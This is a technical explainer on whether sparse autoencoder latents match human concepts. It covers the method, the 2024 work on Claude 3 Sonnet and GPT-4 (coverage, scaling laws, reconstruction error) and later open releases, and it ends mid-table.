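# Do sparse autoencoder latents correspond to human concepts in production language models?

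## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what would it take to match a concept?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that helps researchers interpret a larger one. It has thousands or millions of units, called latents, and uses a small number of them at a time to represent what a language model computes while processing text. Many latents activate on text that a person would group together, such as Arabic script or court cases, so researchers tend to name a latent after the concept it seems to represent. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI trained autoencoders with millions of latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, both commercial products at the time. Whether a latent's name is accurate is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what the name means, and researchers have meant several different things by such names.

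The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside a neural network in relation to its behaviour.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token. That vector is the activation. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single token. Both blocks read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer L as a plain sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the blocks have added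 since:

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

The residual stream halfway through a model holds the accumulated output of the earlier layers, which the later layers take as input. This makes it a natural place to look for concepts.

Each number in an MLP activation is the output of one neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not, which makes it hard to interpret an activation one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

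The problem is worse in the residual stream, because its individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying a random invertible linear transformation to the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, would produce an identical model with completely different coordinates. Coordinate 300 therefore has no fixed meaning. In an MLP, however, the activation function acts on each number separately, which singles out the neurons as a basis.

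### More directions than dimensions

If single coordinates are the wrong unit, directions may be the right one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here each v is the direction of one model feature, and each a is that feature's strength on the current token. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change what a model writes. There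 are counterexamples to the strong version, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that features with a clear meaning sometimes have a more complicated geometry than a single line. An autoencoder whose latents are all directions would need several latents to cover such a feature.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a readout along one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

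*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest possible case to show that a nonlinear decoder can recover two features from one number with little error if the features are rarely present. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the number is h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is present, h is 1, and if only the second is present, h is −1. The decoder takes the positive part of h for the first feature and the negative part for the second. It makes a mistake only when both are present, because h is then 0, as it is when both are absent. When each feature is present independently with probability p, this decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99 percent at p = 0.01 but only 57 percent at p = 0.3. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

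Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn arrangements of this kind on their own. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

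Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with one of two neurons, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still perpendicular and there are as many neurons as features. Bricken and colleagues found that training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. In their example, a network with one on-off neuron predicts the next token in four mutually exclusive contexts, each with a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in one context and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training favours the neuron that responds to two. Dictionary methods can also recover interpretable directions without superposition,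 so their success is weak evidence for it.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, the task is to find the directions and, for each token, the few that are active. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder solves it approximately, with two layers. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes the value of latent i as

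fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned bias, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes to and c is another bias. Together the dᵢ form the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over a large sample of activations,

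‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty on the total size of the latents' values, and it drives most of them to zero. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the latent's direction, because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Penalizing the number of active latents would be closer to the real aim, but the gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger λ leaves fewer active latents but makes the reconstruction worse.

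Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple method partly because they worried that stronger dictionary-learning algorithms might recover structure from the activations that the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly what the model's next layer could.

This loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity. It includes no labels, descriptions or information about what the model goes on to write, so any correspondence with human concepts is a by-product, and researchers have to establish it after training.

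In a small example, the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) and the autoencoder has five latents. For simplicity, each encoder vector equals its decoder direction, every direction has length 1, every encoder bias is −0.1, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | Value after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | 0 |
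| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.76 | 0 |

Two latents are active. The decoder returns 1.90 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.90 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.14, 1.52, 0.90). This misses x by (0.06, 0.08, 0.10), for a squared error of 0.02. The latent values sum to 2.8, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.30. If latent 1 were labeled "French" and latent 3 "question", we could read the activation as representing a French question, with the latent values giving the strength of each concept.

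The table also illustrates the earlier theory. Three of the five directions have a nonzero first coordinate, so that coordinate on its own would look polysemantic. Latent 4 has a match of 0.08 only because its direction overlaps with those of latents 1 and 3. The bias removes this interference, but it also lowers the two active latents from 2 and 1 to 1.90 and 0.90. In real autoencoders, the L1 penalty has a similar effect, known as shrinkage, because it penalizes larger values more.

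Several later designs change how the autoencoder decides which latents are active:

- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token, so that researchers set the number of active latents directly and shrinkage disappears.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes values below it, passes values above it at full size, and penalises the count of active latents by way of an approximate gradient.
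- BatchTopK, the subject of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), spreads the TopK budget over a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one.
- Matryoshka autoencoders, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation alone, which pushes the earliest latents towards general concepts.

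With k = 2 and no encoder bias, TopK would keep the values 2 and 1 in the example above and rebuild x exactly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large open collection that uses JumpReLU and covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But a better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably make the latents more useful, and Barez and colleagues do not name any design as best for every purpose.

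### What a label can claim

Saying that a latent "is" Arabic script can involve at least six claims, and evidence for one may leave the others open. Part of the difficulty is that a human concept and a model feature are different things. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, as a property that humans understand, or as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the third definition and objected to the second because a network may learn a property that people do not yet understand. A latent could therefore match a model feature that has no name, or track a named concept that the model does not use.

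The most modest claim is that words can describe when the latent fires. Researchers usually write the description by looking at the texts that activate the latent most strongly and identifying what they share. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence. The description should also predict when the latent fires on text that wasn't used to write it, preferably including near misses. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model shows how the strongest examples can make a latent look more specific than it is. When its value is above 5, 98 percent of the tokens are in Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25 percent are.

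A firmer requirement is specificity, which means that the concept should be present when the latent fires. Measuring this requires a test for the concept that does not depend on the latent. Such a test is easy for Arabic script because its characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired, a more than 600-fold enrichment. No comparable test exists for sarcasm or deception, and for abstract concepts Templeton and colleagues used another language model as the judge.

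To measure sensitivity, researchers collect cases of the concept without consulting the latent, then count how many make it fire. Sensitivity and specificity can differ widely. If a text contains 300 Arabic tokens, and a latent fires on 100 tokens of which 90 are Arabic, its specificity is 90 percent and its sensitivity 30 percent. In a random sample, Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic-script latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that a different Arabic-script latent fired on exactly those five. They put more weight on specificity, reasoning that it rules out polysemanticity. That is fair for testing whether a latent has a single meaning, but someone who wanted to use the latent to detect the concept would also need high sensitivity. For their example latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues set out to establish specificity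 and influence on behaviour, but not sensitivity.

Influence on behaviour means that changing the latent changes the output in the way the label implies. The evidence has to come from intervention, since the autoencoder could have picked up a pattern in the text that plays no part in the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. The autoencoder's training never used the model's output, so this result is an independent check on the label. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction also discards whatever the reconstruction missed, and the damage can look like an effect of the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original activation h, giving h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where D is the matrix of decoder directions and z and z′ are the latent values before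 and after the edit. They also recommend comparison edits of the same size and measurements of behaviour that the edit should not change.

A latent may pass all of these tests and still fail to separate its concept from closely related ones. The Arabic latent also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so it is an accurate match for the script but not for the Arabic language. Its specificity for the language would still look excellent in a corpus with very little Farsi or Urdu, so averages over ordinary text cannot settle which concept it matches. Researchers have to construct examples in which a related concept is present and the target is absent, test the latent on them, and then check that editing the latent changes the target but not the related concept.

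The most ambitious claim is that the latent is a unit the model itself uses, and a successful edit is not enough to establish this. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and co-authors (2024), in which a direction has two components. One tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. An edit along the combined direction uses the concept's signal to activate the second component, so the answer changes as predicted, but through a route that the unedited model does not use. Conversely, if two pathways carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing even though the model relies on it. Shi and colleagues accordingly set their top grade of evidence well above successful intervention. It requires an account in terms of features to predict internal and behavioural results that were not used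 to fit it.

Recurrence across models offers some indirect support. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random start and found an Arabic-script latent in it whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. They remained agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

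### Small models in 2023

Two teams brought the method to wide attention in 2023, both using models far smaller than commercial ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in September, mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. By an automated interpretability score, their latents beat individual coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. One latent fired only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; other latents covered those in "we'll" and "don't". In October, Bricken and colleagues reported on their one-layer transformer, whose 512 MLP neurons they split into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072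 latents, trained on 8 billion activations. Most of their detailed analysis concerned a dictionary of 4,096. They judged the typical latent interpretable and much closer to a single meaning than the typical neuron, but they had picked the latents for their closest tests, including the Arabic one, because those were easy to check. They also acknowledged that a one-layer model is a favourable case, since each latent acts on the output almost linearly, and that the findings might carry over less well to deeper networks. Templeton and colleagues later recalled that the main worry at the time was that the method might not scale to state-of-the-art models, either because of the engineering or because large models work differently in some basic way.

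## What did training on production models find, and what did it miss?

In 2024, two companies trained sparse autoencoders on models their customers were using. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published results on GPT-4 in June. Both teams found many latents that a person could name. Anthropic's team also found that its autoencoders lacked latents for information the model could clearly provide, and OpenAI's team found that GPT-4 predicted text much worse when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the model's original activations.

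### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic studied the version of Sonnet then in production, which had been fine-tuned as an assistant and whose size the company did not disclose. Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training a sparse autoencoder on it takes less compute. Features that several earlier layers build together also appear there in one place.

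"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Roughly 2 percent of the latents in the smallest autoencoder, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The largest autoencoder therefore has only about 12 million live latents, and most of what follows about its coverage depends on that number.

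Anthropic trained the autoencoders on text similar to Sonnet's pretraining data. The training data included no images and none of the formatted user-assistant conversations that Anthropic uses in fine-tuning. If the latents behave sensibly on images or chats, they have therefore generalised from plain text.

### Narrowing down what a latent responds to

The best known of these latents responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. To test whether the latent depended on English, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. This latent had the highest average activation of any in the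 dictionary for every sentence.

This is an easy test of sensitivity. Each sentence has the bridge as its subject and describes it, so success is weak evidence that the latent responds to passing mentions. The team called it a basic check and left a proper measurement to later work.

The latent also fires on pictures of the bridge. Some latents fire strongly on many images regardless of what they show, so Templeton and colleagues removed every latent that was active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Among those left, the bridge latent ranked highest for a picture of the bridge. The next two respond to places in San Francisco and to San Francisco phone numbers.

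Even in plain English, the concept activates more than one latent. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents are the Golden Gate Bridge latent, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Someone who saw only this phrase could give several of them the same label, and would need other sentences to tell them apart.

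The team also looked at a more demanding case, programming, where it is possible to say exactly whether something is correct. One latent in the 1-million dictionary fired almost continuously after a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. It fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in a set of English walking directions, which suggests that it was neither specific to Python nor a general detector of misspellings. It also fired on other code errors, including a division by zero and a call to repeat a string −1 times. In the training text, the team found it active on array overflows, writes to a null pointer and assertions that 1 equals 2. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspected that other latents cover other kinds of error.

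Another latent in the same dictionary responds to functions that add. It fires on the name "bar" when a program defines "bar" as a function that returns x + y, but not when the function returns x * y. It also fires on "bar" when "bar" merely calls another function, "foo", that adds, but not when "bar" calls a function that multiplies. The name is the same in every case, so the latent cannot be a response to the word. Code makes it easy to build such tests, which distinguish a concept from closely related ones. Clamping the code-error latent or the addition latent also changes Sonnet's output in a way that fits that latent's label.

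Some latents cover both a concept and discussion of it. A latent for security vulnerabilities fires on unsafe code and on images of people getting past security measures, and one for software backdoors fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Latents for basic Python syntax were narrower, carrying over in part to related languages such as Java but not to distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error latent was the only code latent the team had found that clearly spans many languages.

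Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge latent and others like it because they were easy to interpret, and said their aim at this stage was to show that such latents exist. To check the specificity of the bridge latent and three others, they had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations of each. The tests with other languages, images and code used only a handful of inputs, which is enough to rule out a wrong label, as the English misspelling did, but too few to estimate how often a latent fails to activate when its concept is present.

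### Keeping 16 million latents alive

OpenAI's autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues took activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to hold many features but, they judged, not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They fed the model passages of only 64 tokens, so none of the activations reflected longer context. Only 7 percent of the latents were dead, which left about 15 million live ones. Anthropic's largest dictionary had fewer live latents, despite having twice as many latents in total.

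A latent with a value of zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error supplies no gradient to correct it. If its encoder vector drifts to where no activation makes it fire, the latent stays at zero permanently. In OpenAI's experiments without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents ended up dead.

TopK does not solve this problem by itself, since a latent that never ranks among the k largest on any token gets no gradient either. It did give a better reconstruction than ReLU autoencoders at the same sparsity, by a margin that grew with the size of the dictionary. For the dead latents, Gao and colleagues credit two other changes. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out reading from the same direction it writes to, and is active on tokens it can help to rebuild. They also added an auxiliary term to the loss:

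‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here e = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the active latents did not reconstruct, ê approximates e using a set number of dead latents, those with the largest values, and α is a small constant. The extra term gives the dead latents a gradient that trains them to reconstruct e. Once a revived latent ranks among the k largest on some tokens, ordinary training updates it. The procedure does not favour latents that a person can name, so a low share of dead latents shows efficient training, not interpretability.

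### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller training runs, that predicts how well a larger one will do. The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues varied both and found that the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute when they divided the compute between latents and steps in the best way. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used the fit to choose how long to train the 34-million-latent dictionary.

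Gao and colleagues published a formula for the error that remains when training has converged, as a share of the variance in GPT-4's activations. With n latents, of which k are active on each token, it is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the right-hand term does not depend on dictionary size. With 32 active latents and a dictionary of 16 million, the formula gives about 0.10 for the left-hand term and 0.20 for the right-hand one, so about 30 percent of the variance remains unexplained. Doubling the dictionary would cut the left-hand term by about 11 percent and bring the total to about 29 percent. However large the dictionary, the total would not fall below about 20 percent. With 128 active latents, that minimum is about 18 percent.

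These are extrapolations from a fit that holds only while k is small compared with the dimension of the activations. The team was at first unsure why the error should have a floor. One possible explanation they give is that activations also contain structure other than sparse directions, with plain noise as the extreme case. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and that adding latents reduces the error less for these models.

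A lower loss does not necessarily mean better latents. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could assign a latent to every possible activation and reconstruct all of them perfectly, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to interpret. Finite dictionaries are far from that limit. Even so, a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach, which affects any comparison between dictionaries of different sizes.

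Anthropic's team tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, which improved the measures they were optimising but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify. They kept the ordinary loss because low values of it tended to go with interpretable latents, but acknowledged that they had no principled way to weigh reconstruction error against sparsity. Gao and colleagues tried to get around this with separate measures of quality. Most of these improved as the total number of latents increased. When more latents were active at once, simple patterns of tokens became worse explanations of when a latent fires, while other measures improved up to a point.

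### Concepts too rare to get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the 34-million dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They gave the model each borough's name and took the five latents most active on its final token. Claude then described what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the borough. This method can miss a latent that ranks sixth or fires on an earlier token, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. But it also counts a latent as found based only on its description, without checking that the latent fires on most mentions of the borough.

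The team tested what determines whether a concept gets its own latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name so that they could count how often each appears in text. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones mostly did not, though larger dictionaries had latents for rarer elements. In every dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The three dictionaries' curves of this chance against concept frequency nearly coincided when rescaled by the number of live latents.

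| Latents | Dead | Live | One over the live latents, as mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

For the largest dictionary, one over 12 million is about 83 mentions per billion tokens. A concept mentioned 500 times per billion tokens should usually have its own latent, and one mentioned 10 times should usually lack one.

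A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is about 83 times too rare for this dictionary. By the same rule, finding it would take a dictionary with around a billion live latents. That would mean training almost 3 billion latents if 65 percent died, as in Anthropic's largest run, or about 1.1 billion at OpenAI's rate of 7 percent. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, so a billion latents for a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions require 10 trillion weights at a single layer. The dictionary would also need more training text, since 40 billion tokens contain such a concept only about 40 times. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and expected that finding them all, at every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had.

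The rule has limits. The text used to train the autoencoders closely resembled Sonnet's own training data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a concept's frequency on the model from its effect on the autoencoder. Word counts are also unreliable for names such as "lead", which is a verb as well as a metal. They can't measure how often deception or sarcasm occurs, because text often contains these without naming them, so there is little basis for using the formula to predict whether a dictionary has a latent for such a concept.

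It is also unclear what a missing latent means. Templeton and colleagues plausibly inferred from the missing boroughs that Sonnet contains many more features than they had found. But Sonnet's ability to list the boroughs shows only that the information is somewhere in the model, and it may not be stored as one direction per borough at the middle layer. The team noted that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. Some of the missing boroughs may be represented by similar combinations, and a larger dictionary would then create single latents for combinations that the model stores in parts. There is evidence that larger dictionaries also add something new, as well as splitting existing latents into narrower ones. For example, the two larger dictionaries contain a group of latents for earthquakes, and the smallest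 has nothing similar among the latents closest to them.

### Running GPT-4 on the reconstruction

Coverage measures only whether the latents include concepts that somebody thought to look for. A more general test is to replace the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the model then predicts the next token. When Gao and colleagues did this with the 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a language model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

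On the measure that earlier work had used, the same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent. That measure compares the reconstruction with the result of setting the activation to zero:

score = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the model's prediction loss under one of the three conditions. If a model had a loss of 2.0 normally and 12.0 with the residual stream set to zero, a score of 98.2 percent would correspond to a loss of 2.18 with the reconstruction. Zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the model has computed up to that layer, which makes the denominator so large that even a poor reconstruction can score well.

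The 10 percent figure looks severe for a related reason. A language model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows, so the last small improvements take the most compute, and a slightly faulty reconstruction loses these improvements. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the latents hold a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. It is still a meaningful measure of the error, because a strong model differs from a weaker one by small improvements in loss. For anyone who wants to explain what GPT-4 can do that a weaker model cannot, the reconstruction is missing a large part of what needs explaining.

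Researchers can edit a single latent without this damage by adding only the resulting change to the original activation, but part of the model's computation still depends on information in the activation that no latent describes.

### The part no latent describes

Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that this missing material seemed unusually important. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised a model's loss more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports follow-up work by Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee, who found that the effect disappears when the comparison instead moves the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Presumably moving in a random direction has little effect on the model, so Gurnee's comparison made the errors look unusually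 harmful. The errors do harm predictions, but apparently no more than other realistic changes of the same size.

Engels and colleagues studied the errors, which they call dark matter, of open autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict an autoencoder's error from the activation. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. If an autoencoder had simply failed to learn some directions, its error would be a linear function of the activation, so the predictable part may consist largely of features that a larger autoencoder would learn. They call the unpredicted part nonlinear error.

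In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a given number of active latents. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. This agrees with the floor in OpenAI's scaling law, which the team took as their starting point, and suggests that the floor consists of something other than rare concepts that do not yet have a latent. In some other layers, however, the nonlinear part fell slightly as dictionaries grew.

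Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The one for nonlinear error did modestly worse, leaving 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. The team also kept the original decoder and replaced the encoder with a slower, stronger method of choosing which latents to activate. This cut the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of nonlinear error. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

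More recent work casts doubt on the explained variance figures themselves. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the fact that many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first in a passage. Because variance depends on squared distances, these values can outweigh everything else. In the middle layers of ten open models, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the total error splits into two parts:

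total error = w × (error along the direction) + (1 − w) × (error everywhere else)

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the total error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all the other directions together hold only about 0.11 percent of the variance. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders failed to explain 33 percent of that, but this is just 0.04 percent of the total variance, so they could report 99.96 percent of variance explained. The information that distinguishes one ordinary word from another is mostly in these other directions, where the error was 33 percent.

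The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 percent in the other models, so most of the missing content has some other cause.

The consequences differ for the two production models. OpenAI's team centred each activation and scaled it to the same length before training. For autoencoders trained the same way on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the reported error and the error outside the dominant direction differ by at most about 3 percent. Anthropic's team multiplied all activations by one constant, which does not correct an imbalance between directions. But an autoencoder that captured a direction with 97 percent of the variance would explain close to 97 percent or more of the total. If the true figures for Sonnet were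 anywhere near the reported minimum of 65 percent, no single direction can have dominated that much.

### Open models since 2024

Outsiders could not check any of this on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 because they had no access to the activations. Google DeepMind made the main effort to enable such checks on other models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of Gemma 2 27B. In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2 for the newer Gemma 3 models.

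Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, and of about 1 million in the residual stream at four depths in each model. If Anthropic's frequency rule also held for Gemma, the largest dictionaries would have latents for concepts mentioned as rarely as about once in a million tokens, much like the smallest dictionary for Sonnet. Gemma Scope 2 also covers the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs as well as the residual stream, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had each studied one point in the model. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of each autoencoder on conversations, which Anthropic's training data had lacked. The prompts came from public collections and the answers from Gemma itself.

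For most purposes, Gemma Scope 2's developers recommend dictionaries smaller than their largest. For finding latents connected to a behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests a dictionary of about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active per token. McDougall and colleagues state in their technical paper that researchers have no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality. The open problems they list include how much a dictionary misses and how much this matters in practice. Both questions had come up in 2024 with the London boroughs and the 10 percent figure.

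*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models. The two largest models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The largest of the others is Qwen3.5-27B. The autoencoders have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The team used OpenAI's auxiliary loss, with α set to 1/32, and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the autoencoders. Dead latents therefore seem to be a solved problem, at least at this size.

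All but one of the Qwen-Scope models are base models, and the training data is private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers an alternative for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with a public dataset so others can repeat the training.

The warning about explained variance applies to some of these collections. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the total error in Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times the total in Qwen-Scope. The Qwen team had excluded activations of extreme size from its training data, and when Delisle and Tan also excluded the most extreme 0.8 percent or so, the two errors became almost equal. Evaluating these dictionaries on unfiltered text will therefore make them look much better than they are.

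Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders on Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model than any in the Gemma or Qwen collections. Their dictionary for it had 32,768 latents, four per activation dimension, and they trained it on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The dictionary is useful for studying reconstruction error in a large model, but far too small to repeat Anthropic's coverage tests.

The largest published dictionaries therefore come from two closed models, while most of the detailed error analysis covers open ones. OpenAI released its GPT-2 autoencoders and an online viewer for the GPT-4 latents, and Anthropic published samples of the text that activates its latents. Readers can use the viewer and the samples to check a label against stored examples, but they cannot test a latent from either closed model on a new sentence.

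| Kind of evidence | Models | Can outsiders re-run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents tested across languages, code and images | Claude 3 Sonnet | No |
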